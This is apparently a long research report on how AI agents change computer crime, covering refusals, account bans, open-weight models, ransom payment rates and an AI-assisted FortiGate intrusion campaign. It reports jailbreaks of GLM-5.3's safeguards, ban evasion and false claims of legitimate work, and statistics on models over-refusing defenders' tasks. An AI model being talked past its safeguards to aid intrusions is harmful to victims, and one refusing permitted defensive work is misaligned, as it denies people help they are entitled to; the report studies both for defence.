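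Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, found that state restrictions on the sale of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in methamphetamine, cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but found no sign that people used less of the drug. Large producers, mostly in Mexico, already supplied most of the market. When Mexico restricted the same ingredient, those producers switched to a recipe that didn't need it.

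The laws removed amateurs and left the professionals. This was a poor result for drug policy because customers still wanted the drug and bought it from someone else. The same result would be better for computer intrusion because victims don't seek it out. If a novice can't get an agent and gives up, no professional has to take the novice's place. Amateurs are also the offenders whom AI has made more dangerous.

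### Four controls

AI companies now use four main controls, and most of them depend on the company running the model itself.

| Control | What the company does | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline requests that would help an attack | Come with the download, but users can often remove them |
| Monitoring and bans | Looks for signs of attacks and closes the accounts involved | Impossible on a private copy |
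| Identity checks | Gives approved security workers more help than other users get | Impossible on a private copy |
| Restricted release | Gives the strongest models to selected organisations only | Stops mattering once a comparable model is published |

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity. It banned more than that, but only these cases had enough detail to study. The users were asking for help with the later, more complex stages of attacks. According to Anthropic, the techniques they asked about indicated how dangerous they were, but whether they used a coding agent or connected their own software did not. A company therefore learns more from what customers request than from which product they use. Anthropic expects requests to become a weaker signal as more attackers ask for the same advanced techniques.

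The number of bans, like the number of arrests, doesn't show how much crime was prevented. Nobody has published figures on how many banned users came back under another name or moved to another company. At least one documented attacker used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, so a ban by one company would still have left the attacker with the other's tool.

Bans can also come late. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, closing accounts as it found them. The operators had falsely claimed to be doing legitimate security work, which a company can't check from the conversation alone. At 23 hours per success, a novice's agent could finish about ten break-ins in that time.

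### What a ban costs the attacker

The earlier model of attackers' profits can show how quickly a company must ban accounts to make an attack unprofitable. Suppose a replacement account costs F dollars and lasts L hours before the company closes it. Bans then add F/L to the attacker's hourly cost. The $300 target that took 23 hours on average left the attacker about $11 an hour after paying for tokens. If a new account costs $20, bans make the attack unprofitable only when accounts last less than about 1.8 hours. If the attacker runs twenty agents on one account, they share its cost, so the company would have to close the account within about five minutes.

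Identity checks give the company more time, because an attacker needs a stolen identity or an accomplice for each new account. At $500 an account, the 1.8 hours becomes 45 hours and the five minutes becomes more than two hours. Per-account usage limits also help, because an attacker with twenty agents has to buy more accounts. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that monitoring and identity checks work much better together than either does alone.

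A banned customer always has to pay to come back, while an intruder removed from a victim's network may be able to return for free. A ban also stops every agent on the account at once.

### Evidence that the controls slow people down

In RAND's trial, the model refused at least one request from half of the roughly 78 participants with AI. Of those refused, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, which Aguirre and colleagues say made them less efficient. The trial didn't assign refusals at random, and people who got deeper into an attack probably also asked more of the questions that models refuse, so the results can't show how much further the people who were refused would have got otherwise.

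Having to send three follow-ups is a small obstacle, but it takes a person's time, which cheap tokens don't replace. If an agent refuses to continue at two in the morning, the attack may stall until the user wakes up.

The results from 2026 are less encouraging. Sperisen and colleagues gave a newer agent the same challenges with plain instructions, and it solved all of them. Refusals were also rare in Che and colleagues' benchmark. Both studies used practice targets, though, and it is reasonable for a model to help with exercises that security students do every day. Only the AI companies know how often current models refuse during real break-ins.

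The forum researchers interpret their data as evidence that safeguards work to some extent. Hughes and colleagues found that by late 2024 users were frustrated because ways around safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to older downloadable models that updates couldn't affect, but these were slower and much less useful. Services sold as uncensored chatbots for criminals disappointed their buyers. The sellers of one admitted that a mainstream chatbot could be tricked into doing everything it did.

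Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers" but add enough friction and cost to keep abuse from becoming large-scale. Forum members traded AI accounts and asked for help evading bans, much as they had with social media accounts. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of services that get round safeguards on image generators, since a rising price would mean that the safeguards were working. The price of a resold AI account would similarly show how well safeguards work against intrusion, and it would supply the F in the calculation above.

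Their data end in December 2025. The downloadable models that disappointed forum users then were far weaker than those available a year later.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On hacking tests, it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap for AI in general, with the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. The two comparisons use different tests, so the cyber gap may not be twice as long as the general one.

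In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated the gap between open-weight and frontier models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Refusals by the two open-weight models AISI tested hardly hindered its work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, a nonprofit, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

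Z.ai took more care with the next version. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy includes the effects of that training, but its user can choose not to run the screening and monitoring systems.

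In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer. However, AISI and SaferAI had found the previous version of GLM just as easy to misuse.

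An attacker with such a model does not need an AI company's permission to do some fairly advanced work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks against six releases for about $1,000 each. The researchers were experts, and a novice might have needed more money or failed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

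Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that little would have changed if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public sign of new damage. A run of serious flaws followed in October, including those in PHP. Lambert still largely held to the argument but was "nervous about it", and thought faster growth in incidents was more likely than a sudden change in the kind of harm.

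A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that only denying novices AI tools had kept them from causing one. Novices who could download a capable model in the autumn of 2026 still had to choose targets, organise the work and get paid.

### What refusals cost defenders

In 2005, American drugstore chains opposed restrictions on cold medicine, saying the rules would inconvenience honest customers without stopping illegal sales. Security workers make the same complaint about AI models' refusals. Scale Labs studied conversations in which only defenders asked AI models for help. The models refused outright in 12.2% of them, though the rate varied by task.

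| Defensive task | Refused outright |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's settings | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused most often when the work involved the vocabulary of attacks. Closing attack routes should be the defence that holds up best against cheap agents, but the tasks that support it are among those the models refused most.

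The study can't show that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, because it included no attackers. Half of RAND's participants met a refusal, which looks much higher than Scale Labs' 12.2%, but RAND counted people and Scale Labs counted conversations. If a model refuses 12.2% of conversations at random, a person who has five conversations has a 48% chance of meeting at least one refusal. The two results are therefore consistent with models refusing attackers and defenders about equally often.

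If an AI model refuses both a criminal and a hospital's security team, the criminal can buy a stolen account or download GLM-5.3, but the security team may have rules against doing either. By this argument, each extra refusal hurts defenders more than attackers, and the imbalance grows as open-weight models improve.

AI companies can refuse requests more selectively. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes judging a request by features such as how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow and how much expertise the answer would supply. Advice on strengthening a server's settings scores low on all of these. A working attack on a hospital's software scores high, and a company can limit it to customers whose identity it has checked.

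An approval scheme answers most of the complaint for large organisations. It does less for volunteers who maintain free software or for the staff of a thirty-person accountancy firm, who may not know it exists. The small firm can still get help with installing updates and reading alerts, which is mostly what it needs.

### What the delay is worth

It is already too late to deny attackers the AI tools for the simplest break-ins. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks in June 2026, and Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges. An attacker can now get roughly that much skill without dealing with any company that might refuse, monitor or ban them. Safeguards on the newest models therefore do little to protect a firm that leaves a known vulnerability open.

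Denying attackers AI tools gives defenders of harder targets more time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-6 Astra among the leading models of October 2026. If the six-to-seven-month gap between leading and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability should appear in April or May 2027. AISI declines to predict whether the gap will hold. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight progress had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but a delay can be useful even if it is temporary.

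The value of delaying attackers' access depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected organisations about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But few of the flaws on Anthropic's public list had confirmed fixes by the end of November. Each delay works only once for a given level of skill, since nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

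Whether denial stops attackers also depends mostly on how determined they are. A bored teenager may give up after a refusal or a request for identification, much as the home methamphetamine laboratories closed when cold medicine became awkward to buy. Someone who expects a ransom will pay for another account or another model. Skill matters less here than it did on the forums of 2025, because novices can buy access to open-weight models from hosting companies instead of setting them up themselves. AISI used such hosts for its own tests. The hosts are also place managers, since they can watch for attacks and close accounts, so regulators and insurers could still put pressure on them after a developer has published the weights.

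## Does it help to make stolen data and access worth less?

A novice whose agent has broken into a system still has to make money from the break-in. If making money is the limit on crime once break-ins are easy, measures that reduce the value of stolen data and access should remain more effective than measures that only make them harder to reach. Mobile phones offer a test of this idea in physical theft, because a lock can make a stolen phone less valuable without making it harder to snatch.

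### Phones that stop working

In September 2013 Apple added a "kill switch" that lets owners disable a stolen iPhone remotely. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015). Smartphone thefts in London fell by half. Silicon Republic's *Smartphone thefts plummet after kill switch inclusion* (2015) reports that thefts of all smartphones fell less than iPhone thefts, by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York, as expected when the lock was mainly on iPhones.

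Some phone thieves moved to other brands. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, cites San Francisco police figures in which thefts of Apple products fell 38% and thefts of Samsung products rose 12%. New York's attorney general concluded that criminals had learned to pick phones without a kill switch, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). British car thieves had similarly moved to older cars when only new cars had steering locks. Total smartphone thefts still fell, so the move to other brands cancelled only part of the gain.

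It is less clear how much of the fall the lock caused. Commsrisk describes a Wall Street Journal review that found that after the switch arrived, crime fell in some cities but not in others. It adds that people can reinstall the software on a disabled phone and use it again. A thief can also sell a locked phone for its screen, battery and camera.

London still had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, more than ten years after the lock appeared, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* (2026). Theft counts don't show how many of the thieves sold the phones for parts, but thefts on this scale suggest that somebody is still buying stolen phones.

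Phone thefts in London fell to 71,867 in 2025, and were 19% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The police partly credit a data-sharing arrangement with Apple that closed a loophole thieves relied on, according to *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (The News International, 2026). However, *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (Tahir, 2026) reports that police also broke up a gang they blamed for 40% of the offences. Breaking up that gang could explain the whole fall.

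### Who still pays a ransom

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker then sells the victim the key. Coveware, which advises victims and negotiates with extortionists, has the longest series of payment figures. Its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 77% of the company's clients paid in 2019 and 23% paid in the first quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment.

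Others find similar rates. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, estimates that 28% of ransom demands in 2025 were successful. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that clients of the security firm GuidePoint paid in six of 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. However, a survey by the security firm Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), found a different rate.

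| Source | Period | Cases covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | First quarter of 2024 | Its own clients | 28% |
| Coveware | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Its own clients | 20% |
| Coveware | First quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | 23% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Victims worldwide | 28% |
| Hinton, on GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |

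The 48% payment rate covers only victims whose files the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. If nobody else paid, 27% of all attacks led to payment, which is close to the other estimates. But the 48% matches Sophos's four-year average, so victims with encrypted files may be no more willing to refuse payment than before. Part of the recent fall in Coveware's overall rate may therefore come from the growing number of attacks that steal data without encrypting anything, which fewer victims pay for.

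Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, and expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments. Meanwhile, the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%, so payments per claimed victim fell by between 33% and 39%. The real fall is probably smaller, because gangs sometimes repost old victims or invent new ones. Claims have kept rising, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026.

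Access to hacked companies also got cheaper over this period. Access brokers break into companies and sell the access to other criminals, and their average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. If that price had been holding extortion back, extortion revenue should have jumped, but it didn't. Brokers received only about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what extortionists did, so even free access would have saved the gangs little. Not every gang buys access, and police operations also held down revenue, but the figures fit the prediction that getting victims to pay is the limit on extortion.

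The CL0P gang's attacks are a more direct test of breadth. The gang repeatedly found a flaw in widely used business software, copied data from every organisation it could reach, and demanded money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid.

| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
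|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |

CL0P had roughly twenty times as many victims in the MOVEit campaign as in the GoAnywhere campaign, and perhaps two or three times as many victims paid. These estimates are based on cases Coveware handled itself, so they may miss some payments in the Cleo campaign.

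Attacking many victims at once has worked better for gangs that shut down their victims' systems than for gangs that only steal data. In 2025 the Akira gang used a single vulnerability to attack large numbers of mid-sized companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this approach as cheap, with lower ransom demands than usual and a larger share of victims paying. A novice with twenty AI agents would do better to copy Akira than CL0P.

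### Backups and the threat to publish

A company that can restore its files from a backup doesn't need to buy the decryption key. Coveware lists better backups among the reasons fewer clients pay, though its parent company, Veeam, sells backup software. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that the average ransom payment at Cowbell, an insurer with less to gain from promoting backups, fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. Cowbell's director of claims gave part of the credit to response plans and backups. Neither company compared similar firms with and without backups, so the size of the effect is unknown.

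Backups also have to survive the intrusion. An agent already inside the network can look for them before it encrypts anything, so at least one copy should be somewhere that no account on the network can alter or delete. Even a company with a perfect backup still has to pay for recovery, and Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million. Refusing to pay the ransom therefore hurts the attacker far more reliably than it protects the victim from losses.

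Ransomware gangs responded to victims' backups by stealing files and threatening to publish them. Muncaster (2026), in *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware*, reports that more attackers now skip encryption. This is displacement of method, and so far few victims have paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 only 15% of victims paid when the threat to publish was the only one they faced.

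When a victim pays a gang to stay silent, nobody can check that the gang keeps its promise. Police who took down the LockBit gang in February 2024 found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In 2026, a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their names private. Paying also doesn't remove a company's legal duty to report the theft.

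Some victims will still pay a great deal to keep stolen data secret. The same group's threats against law firms helped push the average payment recorded by Coveware to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. The group got in by phoning staff while posing as IT support, and sometimes by walking into the office. An AI agent can write the script for these calls and may be able to make them, but it can't enter an office in person.

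Victims' refusal to pay for silence about stolen data may now push gangs back to encryption. Coveware expects some to make this change, since encryption has always been better at getting victims to pay. A company that has protected itself against extortion over stolen data therefore still needs defences against encryption.

### Forbidding public bodies to pay

North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that bar public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban. The idea is that attackers will leave hospitals and town halls alone if they know they won't be paid. A ban could change what many public bodies do, since 72% of state and local governments in Sophos' survey paid the ransom when their data was encrypted, the highest share of any sector. But that figure doesn't separate bodies under a ban from the rest, so it can't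 show whether bans work.

A good test would compare attacks on public bodies in states with and without a ban, before and after the law took effect, as the Dutch researchers compared homes built before and after the building rule. Without such a test, the case for bans rests on reasoning, and cheap agents weaken part of that reasoning. A gang that studies its victims may avoid a town that can't pay. A novice's agent that tries every address it finds won't identify which state's law applies until it has broken in, if it checks at all. The ban would then cut the novice's income without preventing the break-in, and a town with poor backups would lose its services for longer than if it could pay.

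Some attackers would also turn to private companies. A ban that covered everyone would avoid this but be harder to enforce, because a company facing ruin has a strong reason to pay in secret.

### Turning access into money

Thieves who steal bank passwords are limited instead by a shortage of the money mules that Herley described. When the bank takes back a stolen transfer, the mule who passed the money on bears the loss. If a thief can recruit ten mules a week and each can handle two transfers, the thief can empty twenty accounts a week, whether AI agents have stolen a hundred passwords or a hundred thousand.

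An agent can help with some of this by writing job advertisements aimed at mules and answering applicants all day. It has more trouble passing the identity check needed to open a bank account, and a mule may still keep the money or talk to the police.

Extortionists have mostly escaped this bottleneck, because a cryptocurrency payment can't be reversed and needs no mule to receive it. They still have to convert it without revealing who they are, but they can pay a laundering service to do that. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, with Chinese-language networks handling $16.1 billion of it. Extortion is therefore limited mainly by the number of victims who will pay.

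AI agents can also help gangs extort victims. Chainalysis reports that some gangs now analyse stolen files to make their threats more specific, and that researchers saw gangs experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025. Language models are well suited to both tasks.

In the earlier model, a 23-hour break-in at $2 an hour costs $46. Suppose a small firm that pays hands over $5,000, and each demand takes five hours of the attacker's own time, worth $100. The attacker then breaks even if one victim in 34 pays, or about 3%. If only 2.5% pay, as in CL0P's MOVEit campaign, the attacker loses money. If an agent handles the demands and the bargaining, the attacker needs only one payer in 109. If the ransom is $59,556, the median that Chainalysis traced in 2025, one in 400 is enough even with the five hours of labour.

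Falling payment rates can therefore drive novices away from small victims, as long as extortion still takes up their time. Payment rates are far too high to protect companies that would pay large ransoms. Some attackers still fail to get paid, and at least one who broke in with AI agents has no known earnings from it.

### Leaving less to find

Companies can also limit in advance what an intruder gains, mainly by keeping less data, splitting up their networks and using credentials that expire. The support for all three comes more from reasoning than from measurement.

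Deleting data should reduce both what a thief can sell and what a victim would pay to keep quiet. The evidence from CL0P's last campaigns is mixed. The files stolen through Cleo were not very sensitive, and Coveware recorded no payments. But the gang's next campaign, in 2025, took sensitive data from Oracle business software, and hardly any of those victims engaged with the gang either. Deletion also helps against AI agents because they can read everything they copy. Language models that searched Enron's email found about four passwords for every employee. Some old passwords no longer work, so deleting old mail removes fewer useful ones than that figure suggests. An accountancy firm must keep client records for years, but it can keep some of them off machines that every employee can reach.

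Splitting a network limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine. Intruders moved between machines in 79% of Coveware's cases in early 2026. That is an upper limit on the share of cases where barriers could have helped, since nobody measured how many intruders they would have stopped. The kind of barrier also matters. If the reception desk's computer can reach the file server with one more password, an agent can look for that password, but if the network allows no connection between the two, the agent needs another route.

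Expiring credentials put a time limit on stolen access. Suppose an intruder steals an eight-hour login session at a random moment during those hours. An agent that needs 23 hours on average has about a 16% chance of finishing before the session ends. The chance is 99% with a stolen password that changes every 90 days. The real gap is narrower, because an agent may use its first few minutes to create another account, or stay on the employee's laptop and steal the next session too.

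Short-lived logins should do more damage to the trade in access. Chainalysis found that surges in payments to brokers come roughly 30 days before rises in ransom payments, which suggests that buyers often take weeks to use what they buy. A login that expires the same day would be useless to them. Brokers could still sell access through unpatched flaws, which doesn't expire.

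## What did the attacker in the FortiGate campaign do when defences held?

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, Amazon's researchers observed an attacker with modest technical skill using AI to get into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are firewalls made by Fortinet that sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and staff who work from home often connect through them. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the campaign. The researchers think the attacker was one person or a small group who spoke Russian and wanted money, and they know of no link to a government.

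The attacker wrote down which targets they had failed to break into and left the notes on a server that anyone could open. The server also held attack plans written by AI, victims' firewall settings and the source code of the attacker's tools. An independent Japanese researcher analysed what appears to be the same server. Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, reports that it held 1,402 files in 139 folders.

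### From the login page to the backups

The attacker began by scanning the internet for the pages that administrators use to manage FortiGates. AI wrote the scripts that ran the scans in bulk, and the attacker seems to have had no trouble with this step. The scans couldn't have found a firewall whose management page was reachable only from a private network.

The attacker then tried commonly reused passwords. The devices the attacker got into had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws, so updating the firewall wouldn't have helped at this step. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped nearly all of these logins, because the attacker had only passwords. A lockout after several wrong guesses would probably have done little, since trying a few common passwords on each of thousands of devices rarely triggers one.

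A firewall's settings file contains a map of the network behind it and passwords that an attacker can recover. The attacker used AI to write programs that decoded and sorted these files. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes a break-in at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker started with an account that could read the firewall's settings but not change them, which was enough to copy the whole file and obtain working passwords for the company's internal accounts. Using different passwords on the firewall and the internal network would have made the file much less useful.

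With those passwords, the attacker could connect to the internal network as a remote employee would. Another AI-written program then listed the machines on the network and ranked them as targets. According to AWS, the program worked well enough but failed in unusual conditions. Requiring a second proof of identity for remote connections would have blocked this step too, and barriers inside the network would have left fewer machines for the program to find.

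In several organisations the attacker then copied the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker did this with ready-made tools that security testers also use, and AI supplied the plans and commands. In at least one organisation, the most powerful administrator account had a password that was either weak or already in the firewall's settings file. A strong, separate password would have stopped the attacker from getting into the account that way.

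The attacker also targeted backup servers, which store passwords that give broad access, sometimes by trying to exploit known vulnerabilities in the backup software. Amazon recommends patching the software, isolating the servers from the rest of the network, and keeping copies that even an administrator can't alter. It thinks the attacker may have been preparing to deploy ransomware, but it describes no ransom demand or payment.

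### Where the attacker got stuck

The notes record repeated failures because the owners had fixed the flaw, closed the connection the attack needed, or ran a version of the operating system without the flaw. The attacker got through one organisation's firewall, but its internal systems withstood the attack. The final assessment was that the main targets there were "well-protected" and had "no vulnerable exploitation vectors".

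AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine work, but couldn't build custom attack code, work out why an attack had failed, or think of another approach. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker ran into trouble when the target didn't match the plan.

On at least one occasion, the attacker gave an AI service the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems that their existing tools couldn't. An AI company will rarely see a clearer sign of a possible attack, though a security tester working with the owner's permission might send much the same request. Amazon doesn't say how the service answered.

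The attacker used one AI service for most of the work and another for help moving around inside a network. Amazon didn't name the services, but CyberInsider identifies two of the models as Claude and DeepSeek.

It is debatable how far this was an attack by AI agents. The attacker's server held a settings file that allowed Claude to run several attack tools without asking for approval each time, which fits the definition of an agent. But much of the campaign consisted of ordinary scripts that AI wrote and a person started. Nick Harris, a security chief whom Williams interviewed, called it "standard automation via custom tooling". The result may therefore not generalise to attacks that rely more on agents. An agent that reads an error message and tries something else might have got past some of the points where this attacker stopped, and some later attackers' agents did keep going.

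The attacker was also improving. In December 2025 they were using a publicly available tool that connects AI models to hacking software, and within eight weeks they had built their own, according to Williams. They may have kept using ready-made software too. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by Team Cymru, a security firm that monitors internet traffic, reports that a free AI attack platform with more than 100 built-in tools was running on a server that Amazon had linked to the campaign. The firm last saw the platform there on 30 January, and by 26 February had found it at 21 internet addresses.

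### Breadth instead of depth

When the attacker met stronger defences, AWS writes, "they simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". The attacker therefore used the persistence that AI supplied to reach more targets. They compromised more than 600 devices in 39 days, or at least 15 a day, which AWS thinks would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. But AWS calls the attacker's work inside networks shallow.

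Moving on was the more profitable choice, even with tokens so cheap. In the imaginary town of careless and careful firms, an hour's work was worth $60 on a careless firm and $6 on a careful one. Both are more than the agent cost, so persisting with a careful firm would still make money, but less than spending the hour on a careless one. An attacker who can't work on every target at once should therefore leave the careful firms until the careless ones run out.

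This attacker still had many potential targets. In June 2026 a researcher found a different attacker's server with working logins for 73,932 FortiGates, roughly half of all those facing the internet according to *FortiBleed* (Paganini, 2026). That implies about 150,000 such devices, and the 600 in this campaign are 0.4% of them.

Moving to softer targets took the attacker almost no extra time or resources. No source mentions any delay, new equipment or new accomplices, all of which can hold back a blocked burglar. A firm that stopped the attacker at the login page didn't displace the attack onto anyone new, because the scanner was going to try every device it found. Displacement is more likely inside the networks, where the attacker had to read the results, ask for plans and decide what to try next. Hours saved on one organisation could go to another, so a well-protected internal network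 may have led the attacker to spend more time on a weaker organisation.

### How the predictions fared

Closing routes worked, as the model predicted. The attacker attributed the failures to patched flaws, closed connections and systems that did not have the flaw, and more attempts with the same tools would not overcome any of these. This is stronger evidence than a survey of careful and careless firms, because the attacker recorded the reason for each failure and had no interest in flattering the victims. However, it covers only the routes this attacker knew about. RAND's agent, running on AI models released around the end of the campaign, exploited known vulnerabilities, so a similar attacker might now get further against unpatched systems, though not against patched ones.

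The prediction about being harder to attack than one's neighbour was less accurate. Agents were supposed to make that advantage less useful by reducing the effort an attack takes, but here the better-protected organisations escaped. One reason is that the prediction depended on agents good enough to break into careful firms given enough time, and this attacker didn't have such agents. The attacker also had far more soft targets than they could work through. Neither condition is permanent. It's unclear from the notes whether another 50 hours of work would have breached any of the abandoned organisations.

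Amazon mentions neither lockouts nor warning messages, so the campaign provides little evidence about their effects. It is at least consistent with the idea that difficulty getting paid limits crime more than difficulty breaking in. The attacker got into hundreds of firewalls and has no known earnings from them, but the campaign may have been discovered before the first ransom demand.

### Amazon as a guardian

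Amazon had no duty to look after these devices, since the firewalls belonged to other people and the attacker didn't use Amazon's cloud service. Its researchers found the attacker's server during routine work and shared what they learned with industry partners. They say this reduced the attacker's effectiveness and let organisations in several countries take protective steps, but they give no figures. They last saw activity on 18 February, and Cybersecurity Dive dates their report to 20 February. Amazon doesn't say whether the attacker stopped, moved to other servers or lost access to the AI services.

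Amazon could warn victims, but only they could remove the intruder from their networks. Taking the management page off the internet wasn't enough, because the attacker had already stolen a file containing the passwords. Victims also had to change every password in that file and look for new administrator accounts.

Victims would have struggled to detect the attacker by looking for suspicious software, because many legitimate security testers use the same tools. AWS instead recommends watching for unusual behaviour, such as remote logins from unexpected places or a machine suddenly copying the account database, but it describes no victim that caught the intruder this way. The only guardian known to have acted was an outsider, who could do so because the attacker was careless. Attackers who secure their servers are less likely to appear in reports like Amazon's, so these reports may make low-skill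 attackers look clumsier than they are.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of what is known comes from Amazon, which sells security services and includes several of its own products in its advice. Amazon's main conclusion is less self-serving, because second factors, strong passwords and closed management pages cost little and don't depend on Amazon. Independent evidence supports parts of its account. Team Cymru's traffic records show that the server Amazon identified contacted FortiGate devices, and the Japanese researcher's files show the same pattern of failing and moving on. Fortinet had not responded to a request for comment when CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* was published.

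Amazon doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried, so it's impossible to calculate a success rate. The 600 devices in Amazon's count would be one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000, but one in a hundred if they tried 60,000. CyberInsider reports a log of a single run that processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries, but dividing 600 by 2,516 wouldn't give the success rate either. Each job in that run started from a firewall settings file the attacker already had, so the log records attempts to get further into networks, not attempts to log in. It's also unclear from the log why the attacker had so many more targets than the 600 devices Amazon counted, though some of the files may have come from earlier break-ins.

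The figure of 600 also counts devices rather than victims. Some organisations had several compromised, and Amazon saw clusters that suggested a company managing firewalls for many clients. Such a company is a place manager, and all its clients could be exposed by one weak password or protected by one rule requiring a second factor. Amazon says the attacker took complete credential databases from "multiple" organisations, which could mean three or a hundred, so most of the 600 break-ins may have gone no further than the firewall.

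How long the attacker spent on each target before giving up is also unknown. Giving up after ten minutes would suggest the attacker was choosing the easiest targets, while giving up after two days would be better evidence that the defences could withstand a determined attempt.

Nobody has reported what happened to the abandoned organisations afterwards. Their passwords were on a publicly accessible server, so other criminals could have copied them before Amazon found it. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* describes a separate campaign that has attacked the same kind of device since at least February 2026, using passwords that owners never changed after earlier leaks. It attributes the campaign to a ransomware group and doesn't connect it to the attacker Amazon described. By October the campaign had reached more than 86,000 devices (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential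 stealing campaign*). With that many victims, it probably reached some of the devices that the earlier attacker entered or gave up on, but there is no published list to check. If other criminals did break into the abandoned organisations, the first attacker's decision to move on only delayed the harm.

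## Did later attackers with AI agents give up on difficult targets?

In the FortiGate campaign, a person chose to move on when defences held, after reading the results and asking an AI service for another plan. In several later campaigns, an agent decided what to do after each failure. Some of these agents worked on one company for about a day, while another abandoned a whole type of software in a single session.

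### Vague instructions and a stolen agent

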